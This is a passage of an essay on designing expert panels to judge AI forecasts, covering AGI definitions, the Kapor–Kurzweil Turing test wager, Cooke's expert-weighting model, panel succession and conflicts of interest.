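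LEAP's definition should produce a clearer No, because failing in a single occupation is enough. But that strictness could later lead a panel to answer No when a system does qualify. Suppose a panel tests 500 occupations, and each test has an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing a qualifying system. That system would have less than a 1% chance of passing all 500 (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%). The panel would need to allow retests or a few failures.

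The requirement that the system be on sale could also divide panel members. OpenAI limited Astra's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The restricted version might outperform most security professionals while the version on general sale refuses some of their work.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with many proposed tests and concluded that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra had only helped formalise and check the proof, so a panel judging Astra should not credit it with the discovery.

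Some of the researchers who rejected Brockman's claim were using other definitions. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales says he is confident there are trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This would be a strong objection if AGI meant matching every human ability, but it matters much less under the charter's definition, because employers rarely pay for such tasks.

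Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, also quoted there, thinks no definition is stable enough to support a judgement either way. She objects to economic value as the standard because what counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and what societies choose to reward. On a panel, she might vote that the question cannot be decided. The organisers could respond by asking members only whether Astra meets the written definition, and letting them record separately whether they think the definition is good.

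People on both sides can also change the standard after seeing the results. Forrester, a consultancy that thinks AGI has arrived in a barely competent form, accuses critics of doing this. It notes that Marcus helped write one definition of AGI and then directed the debate to a list of ten tasks from a bet. Forrester considers some of those tasks closer to superintelligence. Under the bet's terms, success on eight of the ten counts as strong evidence of generality. A panel should not adopt such a test after one side has seen how the system performs.

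### What forecasting platforms do instead

Metaculus tries to avoid these arguments by writing specific tests into its questions. Its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) can stay open until 2200 and was still open in late July 2026. A harder question covers the first general AI system. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, it requires a system to pass a demanding Turing test, reach set scores on exam and coding questions, and assemble a model car or do something equivalent. If so, Astra could not satisfy it through computer work alone. Metaculus does not appear to have announced since the launch that Astra settles either question.

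Even if a system passes these tests, people may not accept it as AGI. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* lets people bet on that possibility. After the Metaculus question resolves, the market's author will decide whether they feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI. In April 2026, the market gave a 76% chance that the criteria would prove too weak, though very few people had traded.

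The Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* relied on a sort of panel, because a Yes required "industry experts" to agree that the milestone had been reached. The rule did not specify which experts or how many had to agree. One trader refused to bet on those terms, saying that industry experts are biased.

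## The Kapor–Kurzweil Turing test wager and other Long Bets

In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with people and a computer and tries to identify the computer. The wager has written rules for choosing a committee, running the test and counting votes, unlike the Manifold market whose rules did not define "industry experts". The wager was the first on Long Bets, a website where people stake money for charity on predictions at least two years ahead. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, runs the site.

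Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) bet $20,000, and each explained in *Bet 1* why he expected to win. Kapor argued that people learn mostly from experience, much of which nobody writes down, so a smart judge would recognize a machine that had learned from books. Kurzweil expected engineers to scan the brain and copy its methods. He thought no set of tricks would let a machine pass a properly designed test without fully human-level intelligence.

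### The rules

The rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), call for a three-person committee. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or send a designee, and those two choose a third member with a "middle ground" position. The Long Now Foundation fills any seat they cannot fill. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer to seem human. It writes the detailed procedures but doesn't vote on whether the computer has passed.

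Each judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. All the candidates may invent their life histories. The computer must then pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the foils.

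Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. Otherwise Kapor wins, apparently even if nobody holds a test.

The two bettors can change the rules by agreement, and the committee can change them if either man is unavailable. Changes are allowed only if the rules are inconsistent, unfair, infeasible, or in conflict with Turing's intent of detecting human-level intelligence. The last ground leaves the most room for argument, because people disagree about what passing a Turing test shows.

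Committee members, judges and foils must all be human as people understood the word in 2001. They may not have genetic enhancements beyond the human level of that year, or enhance their intelligence with machine intelligence, whether through an implant or an external computer. This clause fixes the standard of comparison, much as LEAP does by comparing AI with the professionals of 2025. A literal reading, though, might disqualify anyone who uses a phone. The bettors presumably wanted to rule out help during the test, and the committee should state that the clause means this. Seeking judges who have never used a chatbot would be unwise, since they would probably be the easiest to fool.

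### The chance of passing a trial

Suppose each judge independently takes the computer for a human with probability h. The chance that the computer fools at least two of three judges is 3h²(1 − h) + h³, or 3h² − 2h³. This is 0.784 at h = 0.7 and 0.352 at h = 0.4. Compared with a single judge, a majority vote raises the computer's chance of passing if h is above 0.5 and lowers it if h is below 0.5. The effect is smaller if the judges' errors are related, for example because they all ask similar questions. If all three always reached the same verdict, the chance would be h.

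The ranking test is harder for a machine that judges cannot distinguish from the foils. Such a machine is equally likely to finish in any of the four places and must finish in the top two, so its chance of passing is one half. Ties raise that chance, because the machine only has to equal a foil, not outrank it.

The exact figure is 9/16, or about 56%, if each judge ranks the four candidates at random. A candidate has a median rank of 3 or 4 when at least two judges put it in their top half. The three judges can choose their top halves in 6³ = 216 ways. In 168 of these, exactly two candidates have a median of 3 or more, and only those two pass. In another 24, three do, and all three pass. In the remaining 24, only one does, but ties at a median of 2 let an average of 3.25 candidates pass. Overall, an average of 2.25 of the four candidates pass, and each is equally likely to pass, so the chance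 for any one of them is 2.25/4 = 9/16.

If every judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, the first test does not reduce the 56% chance of passing. A computer that failed it would have a median rank of 1, below all three foils, and would fail the ranking test too. But judges may call more than one candidate a machine, and the chance of passing both tests could then be lower.

So a real person entered secretly in the computer's place would fail at least 44% of trials. This matters because the rules require at least three trials in a session without saying how many the computer must pass. They also let people call for sessions before the final one, though the Long Now Foundation can refuse to conduct more than two of these. Assuming independent trials with a 56% chance each, an indistinguishable machine would have these chances:

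| Trials it must pass | In one session | In at least one of three sessions |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 92% | Over 99% |
| Two of three | 59% | 93% |
| All three | 18% | 44% |

A committee that required three passes out of three would usually fail a machine as convincing as a person. If it required only one pass, a much weaker machine could get through by luck. A machine with a 20% chance of passing each trial would pass at least one of three 49% of the time, and at least two 10% of the time. Two out of three seems the most reasonable requirement, but the committee should choose before anybody knows the results.

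### How recent experiments compare

Chatbots have already passed shorter Turing tests. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which a judge chatted with a person and an AI model side by side and chose the one that seemed human. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the person 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time.

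Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). Without this character, their success rates fell to 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, had a success rate of 23%.

The conditions were much easier for the machine than the wager's:

| | The wager | Jones and Bergen |
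|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours with each candidate | 5 or 15 minutes with both candidates together |
| Judges | Three people chosen by the committee | Students and paid online participants |
| Candidates | One computer and three people | One computer and one person |
| Decision | A verdict on each candidate, and a ranking | Which of the two is human |

A later experiment tested the 15-minute version with 205 new participants. GPT-5 won 59% of the time. LLaMa-3.1-405B again won 56%, so tripling the time didn't noticeably help people detect it, though ELIZA's win rate fell from 23% to 17%. But judges still had only about seven and a half minutes with each candidate, a sixteenth of the time the wager allows. Dolan notes that researchers haven't yet tested whether computer scientists would make better judges.

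A machine that is judged human 73% of the time is also distinguishable from a person, because a judge who had learned the pattern could reverse every guess and be right 73% of the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues for a similar reason that a machine should never do better than 50%, and says that such experiments show only that developers can optimise AI for a simple test on which people perform badly. The committee could address this by giving its judges practice rounds against several models and telling them afterwards which candidates were human.

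An experiment with one candidate at a time comes closer to the wager's first test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, people talked to a person or a machine for five minutes. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. In a second group, of students, the figures were 77% for GPT-4o and 71% for people. At these rates, with three independent judges, GPT-4o would have an 87% chance of passing the first test, compared with 80% for a person. These numbers would probably change in a two-hour conversation, which would give a judge much more time to catch a candidate contradicting itself.

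Other results vary with the setting. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder, but in 36 games the judges were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for their accuracy in the decided games is wide, from about 35% to 67%. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a far larger game, in which over 1.5 million players held two-minute chats. Those talking to a bot recognised it 60% of the time.

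Machines are much less likely to pass for human when judges can hear them. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), the most convincing speech system passed for human in 38% of English responses, compared with 87% for real speakers. The wager allows only text, so Kurzweil's computer doesn't have to sound human.

People often cite a lower standard, fooling 30% of judges for five minutes. *Who are you?* points out that Turing's five-minute figure was part of a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, not his criterion. Organisers of a 2014 contest nevertheless announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. When the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether this settled the bet, Kapor replied "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Kurzweil also found the chatbot lacking, although accepting the claim would have helped him win. The bet's written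 rules made it easier for both men to reject a weak test.

### What the committee must settle before 2029

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have announced judges, detailed procedures or a date for the final session. Commenters on Manifold's *AGI When?* knew of no planned test either. The committee can't use the best-known Turing test contest, the annual Loebner Prize, because it ended in 2019.

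After the number of passes, the most important decision is who will judge. The rules leave this to the committee's "best judgment", and Turing didn't specify how sophisticated a judge should be. Kapor assumes a clever judge determined to expose the machine, while Kurzweil assumes a competent one. Choosing three passers-by could give Kurzweil an easy win, but three specialists in chatbot weaknesses might detect a flaw that has little to do with intelligence, such as an unusual rhythm of replies.

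Bergen thinks the models in his study passed by showing humanlike traits, including mistakes, and that these are not the kind of problem-solving intelligence Turing had in mind. Kapor could use this to argue that the present rules no longer serve Turing's intent. Kurzweil could reply that two hours of questioning by good judges would test much more than small talk. While both men are available, neither can change the rules without the other's agreement.

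The rules also require the committee to devise a way to break its own deadlocks. It must make sure that no person helps the computer and no AI helps the foils. Whoever calls a session may also choose the computer, so the committee should decide in advance who chooses it for the final session. Otherwise Kapor's side might try to enter a weak machine. The committee could let Kurzweil choose and require him to name the model and its instructions beforehand.

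In the San Diego experiments, standard models played a human character when researchers told them to. This makes one Manifold commenter's doubt, that anyone would train an AI to lie well enough to pass, less of a worry. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and thinks they are good at it. But the developer of a 2029 model might forbid such use, so the committee should find out early whether it does.

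Forecasts of the wager have to account for whether anyone will hold the test, as well as whether a machine could pass it. The combined forecast for the wager on Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, was 85% in October 2025. A few months earlier, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60%, and that market resolves only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a suitable machine will exist, a 75% chance that somebody will then hold the test, and an 80% chance that the machine will pass. Kurzweil's chance of winning through a test is then 54%, though Kapor could also concede without one.

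The final verdict will be weak evidence of whether either man reasoned well. The models that now pass short tests learned largely from text, the route Kapor thought would fail, and their developers didn't have to scan a brain, though Kurzweil had expected they would. Kurzweil could therefore win the bet even though he was wrong about how it would happen. Long Bets' rules call for a public examination of the original arguments when a bet ends, which would be a good occasion to discuss both men's reasoning.

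### How other Long Bets were settled

The general rules of Long Bets are much shorter than those of the Turing wager. If both bettors are alive and agree on who won, that settles the bet. Otherwise the Long Now Foundation decides. One side must win outright, and the foundation must approve the terms at the start. The foundation's *Long Bets 02013 Update* (2013) reports several judgements, including that Russia had not become the world's leading software producer and that the way Americans elect presidents was largely unchanged in 2012.

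The most famous Long Bet needed little judgement. In 2008 the investor Warren Buffett bet Ted Seides, of the firm Protégé Partners, that the S&P 500 share index would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years, after fees. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* reports that Seides conceded in May 2017, seven months before the deadline. Anyone could look up the index, but the audited hedge fund results were confidential. Gwern points out that Buffett could see them and Long Bets could not, so the foundation might have struggled to check the answer if Seides had disputed it. A panel judging AI forecasts would have the same problem if only one company could see the decisive test results.

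The bet between the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker was far harder to settle. In 2017 Rees bet $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. A bioerror is an accident that does as much harm as a terrorist attack. COVID-19 easily caused enough casualties, but the outcome depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory or spread naturally from animals.

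UnHerd reported that the bet was still open in 2021, after its term had expired. In *On paternalism*, Grunberg quotes the columnist Ross Douthat, who wrote that it was waiting for an answer about the origin of the virus. Ridley, a science writer and friend of both men, expected Rees to pay but thought this would probably be the wrong result. It is unclear how the bet ended.

The bettors needed a standard of proof, a last date for new evidence and a default outcome, and careful wording about casualties would not have helped. Annulling the bet would have been a reasonable default, but the rule that one side must win seems to exclude it.

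The verdict mattered even though the stake was small. According to The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, Rees thought that identifying a "villain" for the pandemic would worsen relations between the United States and China. Bettors may have good reasons to settle such a dispute quietly, which is fine when only their own money is at stake. But if a forecasting platform used their agreement to score thousands of other people, it might record an outcome that nobody had established. A platform should therefore treat a concession as evidence about the event and still check the facts.

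Some bets never begin. In 2022 Elon Musk wrote that AGI would most likely exist by 2029, and Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, list five tests, of which an AI would have to pass three:

- explain the characters and conflicts in a film
- answer questions about a novel that require real understanding
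- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from ordinary instructions
- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Other people added money until the pool reached $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside the Turing wager, but Musk had not replied when the article appeared.

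The list is clearer than most definitions of AGI, but judges would still have to decide what "reliably" and "competently" mean. Four of the five tests need no robot, so a system that could not cook could still win. The tests also reflect Marcus's idea of AGI, and Musk never agreed to them. A panel can judge a public forecast without the forecaster's consent, but it should use the forecaster's own definition if there is one and otherwise state that the definition is the panel's.

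### Criticism of Long Bets

Gwern argued in 2017 that the Long Now Foundation should consider closing Long Bets. In 15 years the site had registered only 29 bets, most of them in the first few years. It had also published predictions that nobody could judge, such as one that a "polarity between content and context" would replace linear time. Gwern offered to bet against several of the more definite predictions, but almost nobody accepted.

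Even odds are part of the problem. Someone who thinks an event 40% likely can bet against someone who thinks it 60% likely, but someone who is certain it will happen can't bet against the 60% believer, because both would take the same side. Even odds also reveal very little about what bettors believe. Mind Matters' *A science wager predicted COVID* quotes Rees as saying that some better-informed colleagues had thought a biological catastrophe more likely than he did, but the bet didn't record his probability or theirs. Without recorded probabilities, a panel could not calculate a Brier score for either bettor.

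The money grows slowly too. Under the site's rules, stakes go into a cautious fund and the foundation keeps half the growth. Gwern guessed that this would leave about 3% a year for the winner's charity, compared with 7% from shares. At those rates, a bettor with probability p of winning a t-year bet raises more for their charity on average by betting than by investing in shares only if 2p × 1.03ᵗ is greater than 1.07ᵗ. For a two-year bet, p must be above 54%. Beyond about 18 years, even a bettor who was sure to win would raise more by investing alone. Over the 27 years of the Turing wager, one man's stake in shares would grow to about 1.4 times what the winner's charity would receive from both stakes. Buffett and Seides avoided this problem by keeping their stakes out of the site's fund.

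The foundation told Gwern that it planned to review the fund's performance publicly and would keep the list of faulty predictions in mind if it ever updated the site. The programmer who wrote the original software gave a fuller, unofficial reply in the comments on *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (jefftk, 2019), which makes a similar calculation. The programmer accepted the arithmetic but said that people make these bets to state a prediction clearly and be accountable for it, not to raise the most money. Kevin Kelly's *The Million Dollar Long Bet* gives much the same purpose.

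This is a fair answer to the complaint about returns, but it doesn't explain why so few people use the site, which limits how many people its bets can hold accountable. Gwern knew of no complaints about the verdicts on the nine or so bets that had ended by 2017. That is mildly reassuring, but nine cases without a complaint are statistically compatible with a complaint rate as high as 28%, and few of those bets were as hard to judge as the origin of COVID-19.

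## Choosing the members and replacing them over decades

People who set up a panel in 2026 to judge a forecast in 2056 will probably never meet the members who deliver the verdict. They have to choose the first members and decide who will choose the later ones.

### Ways to fill the seats

The simplest method is to let the host institution appoint everyone. The NBER's president, for example, appoints experts in macroeconomics and business cycles to its recession-dating committee after consulting the chairs of the committee and the board. This is quick, and the president is well placed to judge the candidates' work. But a president with strong views could gradually fill a committee with people who share them.

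When a forecast is a dispute between two people, each can choose a member, and those two members can choose a neutral chair, as in the Turing wager. Both sides then know that somebody on the panel will take their arguments seriously. But if each member always votes for the side that chose them, the chair alone decides. The method also needs two recognisable sides, but a public forecasting question may have a thousand forecasters with probabilities anywhere from 1% to 99%.

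Drawing lots from a qualified pool makes it hard to pack the panel, provided nobody can pack the pool. Chance can still produce a lopsided panel. Suppose 12 of the 30 people in a pool expect rapid progress in AI and the other 18 do not. The 12 will have a majority on 30% of random panels of five and 23% of random panels of nine. The organisers can prevent this by drawing separately from each group, for example two from the 12 and three from the 18 for a panel of five.

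If the panel is elected, the organisers must decide who can vote. Forecasters have an interest in choosing judges who agree with them. If 60% of them gave an event a high probability and each forecaster could vote for every seat, that 60% could choose the whole panel. Members of a professional society would have less at stake, though they might prefer famous candidates to careful ones. Any election should take place before people forecast, when voters don't yet know which judges would suit them.

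### Testing candidates with Cooke's classical model

Organisers can also test candidates on questions with known answers. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, weights experts' estimates by how well each expert does on such tests. Analysts have applied it to volcanic eruptions, nuclear safety and food poisoning, among other subjects.

Experts first answer calibration questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For example, a US public health study described in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. For each question, an expert gives three values, judging that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below the first, 50%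 below the second and 95% below the third. The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

The analyst then scores each expert on statistical accuracy, meaning how well the true answers fit those probabilities. If a share sₖ of N answers falls in range k, which has probability pₖ, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

and works out how often an expert whose probabilities were right would get a T at least this large by chance. That frequency is the score, so higher is better. Experts also get a score for informativeness, which is higher when their ranges are narrow.

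An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but it is zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined estimate the best score on the calibration questions. Here is how two experts might compare on ten questions, before any cutoff:

| | Cautious expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each range | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 2, 3 |
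| T | 0.89 | 10.6 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Informativeness | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.028 |
| Share of the weight | 97% | 3% |

The bold expert's ranges are roughly half as wide, but they contained only five of the ten true answers when they should have contained nine.

The analyst applies the weights to the experts' whole probability distributions. Averaging their stated values instead can give absurd results. If two experts' 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11, the average range is 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. In the beef study, the true answer was 200. The average of 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, but combining their distributions gave a middle estimate close to 200, even with equal weights.

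### The dispute over performance weights

Cooke and colleagues analysed 49 studies, in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions. About three quarters of the experts failed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level. To check whether good scores carried over to new questions, the researchers calculated performance weights from 80% of a study's questions and tested them on the rest, using every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, since statistical accuracy was slightly lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54).

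They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each artificial expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. If luck explained the differences, only two or three of the 49 real panels should have had an average accuracy above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Luck might still be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

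*Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008) asked whether performance weights encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly and whether they work on questions not used to calculate them. Cooke (2008) called performance on new questions the most important issue Clemen raised. Clemen tested this by removing one calibration question at a time, recalculating the weights and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but not in a later analysis of 40.

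Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that removing one question biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast for the missing tail falls to 32%. Removing a head shifts the forecast towards tails by the same amount. Their argument is sound, though the same bias can arise when an analyst holds back 20% of the questions.

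Cooke co-wrote both of the favourable analyses, and both use the method's own score to measure its performance. Colson and Cooke cite some support from a different measure. In an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, the middle estimate from performance weights was closer to the truth in 74% of predictions on new questions.

Evidence from yes-or-no forecasts is weaker. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues describe a forecasting tournament whose organisers grouped one year's best forecasters together the next year without telling them. These groups had better Brier scores than the others, and Cooke's weights slightly improved one group's score further, but neither difference was statistically significant. More confident forecasters were not reliably more accurate, so panel organisers shouldn't treat confidence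 as a sign of skill.

Cooke's test also assumes that the calibration questions are independent, which questions about AI may not be. One new training method could raise scores on ten AI benchmarks at once, and an expert who failed to foresee it would look wrong ten times because of a single mistake. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated questions with shared causes and found that the usual test rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo also calculated that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more information than about 15 independent ones. Organisers should therefore take questions from different periods and include some on subjects other than AI.

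Such tests are probably best used to screen candidates, with everyone who passes getting an equal vote. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that equal averaging works well for panels of language models when every model is strong, but becomes fragile when unreliable ones join. Screening should protect a human panel from much of this problem. Cooke's weights can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, seven experts' weights ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which 13 questions the analyst used. A panel that gave one person all the votes would also have to start again when that person retired.

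### Which expertise each verdict needs

The classical model tests how well people estimate quantities. A panel also has to interpret wording and old documents, so organisers need other tests for those skills:

| What the panel must decide | Useful expertise | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an AI system really achieved a result | AI research | Find leaked answers or human help in old results |
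| Whether that result meets the criteria | Law | Rule on past disputes about the wording of forecasts |
| What people could have known at the time | History | Find later information in a file of old documents |
| What probability the evidence justified | Forecasting | Make forecasts from old evidence files without knowing the outcomes |

An event verdict mainly needs AI researchers and at least one person with legal training. For a probability verdict, forecasters and historians should have most of the votes. AI researchers are the most likely to know the outcome already, so they could explain the technical documents to the panel without voting. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council required every member to have research training in AI, which suited its technical questions better than it would suit a probability verdict.

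Organisers should also test whether subject knowledge helps, since Tetlock's specialists had an advantage on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

### Who appoints the successors

Robert Hall chaired the NBER's committee from its creation in 1978 until Valerie Ramey succeeded him in 2024. The NBER appoints new members for their expertise, and one of the committee's stated goals is to keep its dates consistent with earlier ones. New members therefore take over a method without having to share their predecessors' opinions.

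*A Wager on the Turing Test* says that if Kurzweil or Kapor can neither serve nor name a replacement, the Long Now Foundation must do its best to appoint somebody who represents his views as expressed in his original essay. This protects him from a hostile replacement, but it also ties the replacement to his views as of 2002, even if modern chatbots would have changed his mind. The rule suits a seat that belongs to one side of a bet, but it would be a poor way to replace a neutral member.

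Courts are a better model for neutral seats. When a judge dies or retires, a new judge takes over the unfinished cases and follows the earlier rulings, but has no duty to think like the person who left.

Charitable trusts can last indefinitely. If no trustee is left, a court can appoint one. If the trust's purpose has become impossible, a court can redirect the money to a similar purpose under a rule called cy-près. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), a Massachusetts court let a bequest for campaigning against slavery go towards educating former slaves, because the United States had by then abolished slavery.

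A panel's founders could write a similar rule for its money, which might pass to another body that evaluates forecasts. They should be much more cautious about replacing the forecasting question, because people have already given probabilities for the original, and a similar question may have a different answer.

### How long members should serve

Long service helps keep standards consistent, and members with permanent seats don't need to please anyone to be reappointed. But a person who learned about AI in 2026 may understand it poorly in 2050. Long-serving members may also be reluctant to re-examine their own decisions.

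Staggered terms limit how far one appointer can shape a panel. Judges on the International Court of Justice serve nine-year terms, and five of the 15 seats come up for election every three years. A panel of nine could similarly fill one seat each year for a nine-year term. Someone who controlled appointments for four years would choose four members, one short of a majority. If all nine terms ended together, that person might choose the entire panel. Members should serve only one term, so that they have no reason to seek the appointer's approval.

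Even a panel with lifetime appointments needs a plan for replacing members. If each member has a 5% chance of leaving every year, a founding member has a 21% chance of still serving after 30 years. A panel of nine would then have about two founders left on average, and an 11% chance of having none. Volunteers may leave much sooner. Hanea and colleagues studied tournament groups in which 150 people took part. Only eight returned every year for four years, though some of the others had joined late.

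Keeping the original members and naming a few reserves is probably best for a question due within ten years. Staggered terms make more sense for a panel that has to last for decades.

### If the host institution closes

Suppose a host institution has a 2% chance of closing each year. Its chance of lasting 30 years is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If an independent backup faces the same risk, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − 0.98³⁰)², or about 79%.

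| | Still open after 30 years | Still open after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| One host | 55% | 36% |
| At least one of host and backup | 79% | 60% |

The 2% is only an assumption. At 1% a year, a single host would have a 74% chance of lasting 30 years, and at 5% only 21%.

The backup also has to be independent. If half of the 2% risk came from events that would close both institutions, such as the loss of a shared donor, the chance that at least one would survive 30 years would fall from 79% to 69%. Replacing a lost institution promptly would help far more. If the survivor always found a new independent partner by the start of the next year, the panel would lose its host only if both institutions closed in the same year. That has a 0.04% chance of happening each year, so the arrangement would have about a 99% chance of lasting 30 years.

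Open questions can go unjudged if the organisation responsible for them closes and there is no backup. This happened when the prediction market Intrade closed suddenly in March 2013. The Week's *Who (or what) killed Intrade?* reports that people had been betting there on who would be the next pope and on whether the Democrats would keep the White House in 2016. In a notice quoted by Sethi (2013), the company mentioned possible financial irregularities and announced that it had settled all open contracts at "fair market value" as of 10 March. It did not wait for the outcomes, although cardinals elected Pope Francis only three days after that date.

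Settling at the market price is a bad way to score forecasts, though it may be a reasonable way to divide money. Suppose the price implied a 60% chance that the Democrats would win in 2016. Measured against that price, a 60% forecast is perfect and a 20% forecast has a squared error of 0.16. But the Democrats lost, so measured against the outcome, the 60% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.36 and the 20% forecast would have 0.04.

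Intrade's customers couldn't withdraw their money while the company investigated. Sethi, in *A Prediction Market Mystery*, guessed that it had not kept traders' deposits separate from its own funds. A panel's founders should arrange for four things to outlast the host:

- Money should be in a separate trust that the host's creditors can't reach. If the verdict will cost $50,000 at today's prices and the fund grows 2% a year faster than inflation, the founders need to set aside about $27,600 for a panel that meets in 30 years.
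- At least two libraries or archives, preferably in different countries, should have copies of the charter, the evidence files and the members' estimates.
- The charter should list several bodies that have agreed to appoint members, and the order in which they take over if an earlier one closes or fails to act within six months. The Turing wager's rules name nobody to act if the Long Now Foundation itself has closed.
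- The default outcome, usually annulment, should take effect automatically on a fixed date, in case nobody is left to announce it.

### Keeping standards steady

Overlapping terms let new members learn from experienced ones how to apply the criteria. However, overlap can hide a gradual change. If every new member is slightly more lenient than the existing ones, the panel's standards will change little each year, but by 2056 it may accept results that the founders would have rejected.

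Written precedents help later members if they give the reasons for each decision, not just the votes. Members should record which facts decided a case, which arguments they rejected and why anyone dissented. Later members who think of a better reading of the criteria should apply it only to new questions.

Founders can check whether the panel's standards gradually change by having each new generation of members judge the same old cases, perhaps 20, without seeing the earlier verdicts. At the start, two groups chosen in the same way should judge all these cases separately, to show how often people with the same standards disagree. Suppose such groups agree 90% of the time. A later panel with those standards would match about 18 of the 20 original verdicts, with about a 1% chance of matching 14 or fewer. If it matched only 14, and all six differences were changes from No to Yes, the panel would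 probably have become more lenient. Three changes in each direction would suggest that members were applying the criteria inconsistently.

For probability verdicts, the panel should compare the average probabilities as well. If the founders' average was 10% and a later panel's was 18%, hindsight could explain the difference, since later members are more likely to know what happened. The founders should therefore choose obscure developments whose outcomes few people will remember. They should also keep these cases secret and separate from the published precedents, so new members can't look up the earlier verdicts.

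## Keeping judges independent and accountable

Members who understand the criteria and apply them consistently can still reach a bad verdict if they have something to gain from it. The charter should list what counts as a conflict of interest and say what happens to a member who has one. It should also give outsiders a way to check the verdict.

### Interests that can influence a verdict

The most obvious conflict of interest is financial. An engineer with shares in an AI company may gain if the panel announces that the company's system has automated research. The profitable verdict depends on the question, however. Under the October 2025 deal between Microsoft and OpenAI, a ruling that AGI had arrived would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, so employees of the two companies might have hoped for opposite verdicts. A panel member who has bet on the outcome has an even more direct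 interest.

Funding can compromise a judge's independence even if the judge owns no shares in an AI company. A professor who relies on a company for grants or free computing may hesitate to rule that it exaggerated a result.

Many of the people best able to judge AI forecasts have published their own. Somebody who wrote in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2030 will look better if the panel finds that it did. Loyalty to a school of thought is harder to detect. A researcher who has argued for years that language models cannot reason may sincerely find each new result unconvincing. Members may also want a verdict that helps a policy they support. For example, a campaigner for strict AI laws may be quicker than an opponent of those laws to find that a dangerous milestone has been passed.

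### Why the panel can't exclude everyone with a stake

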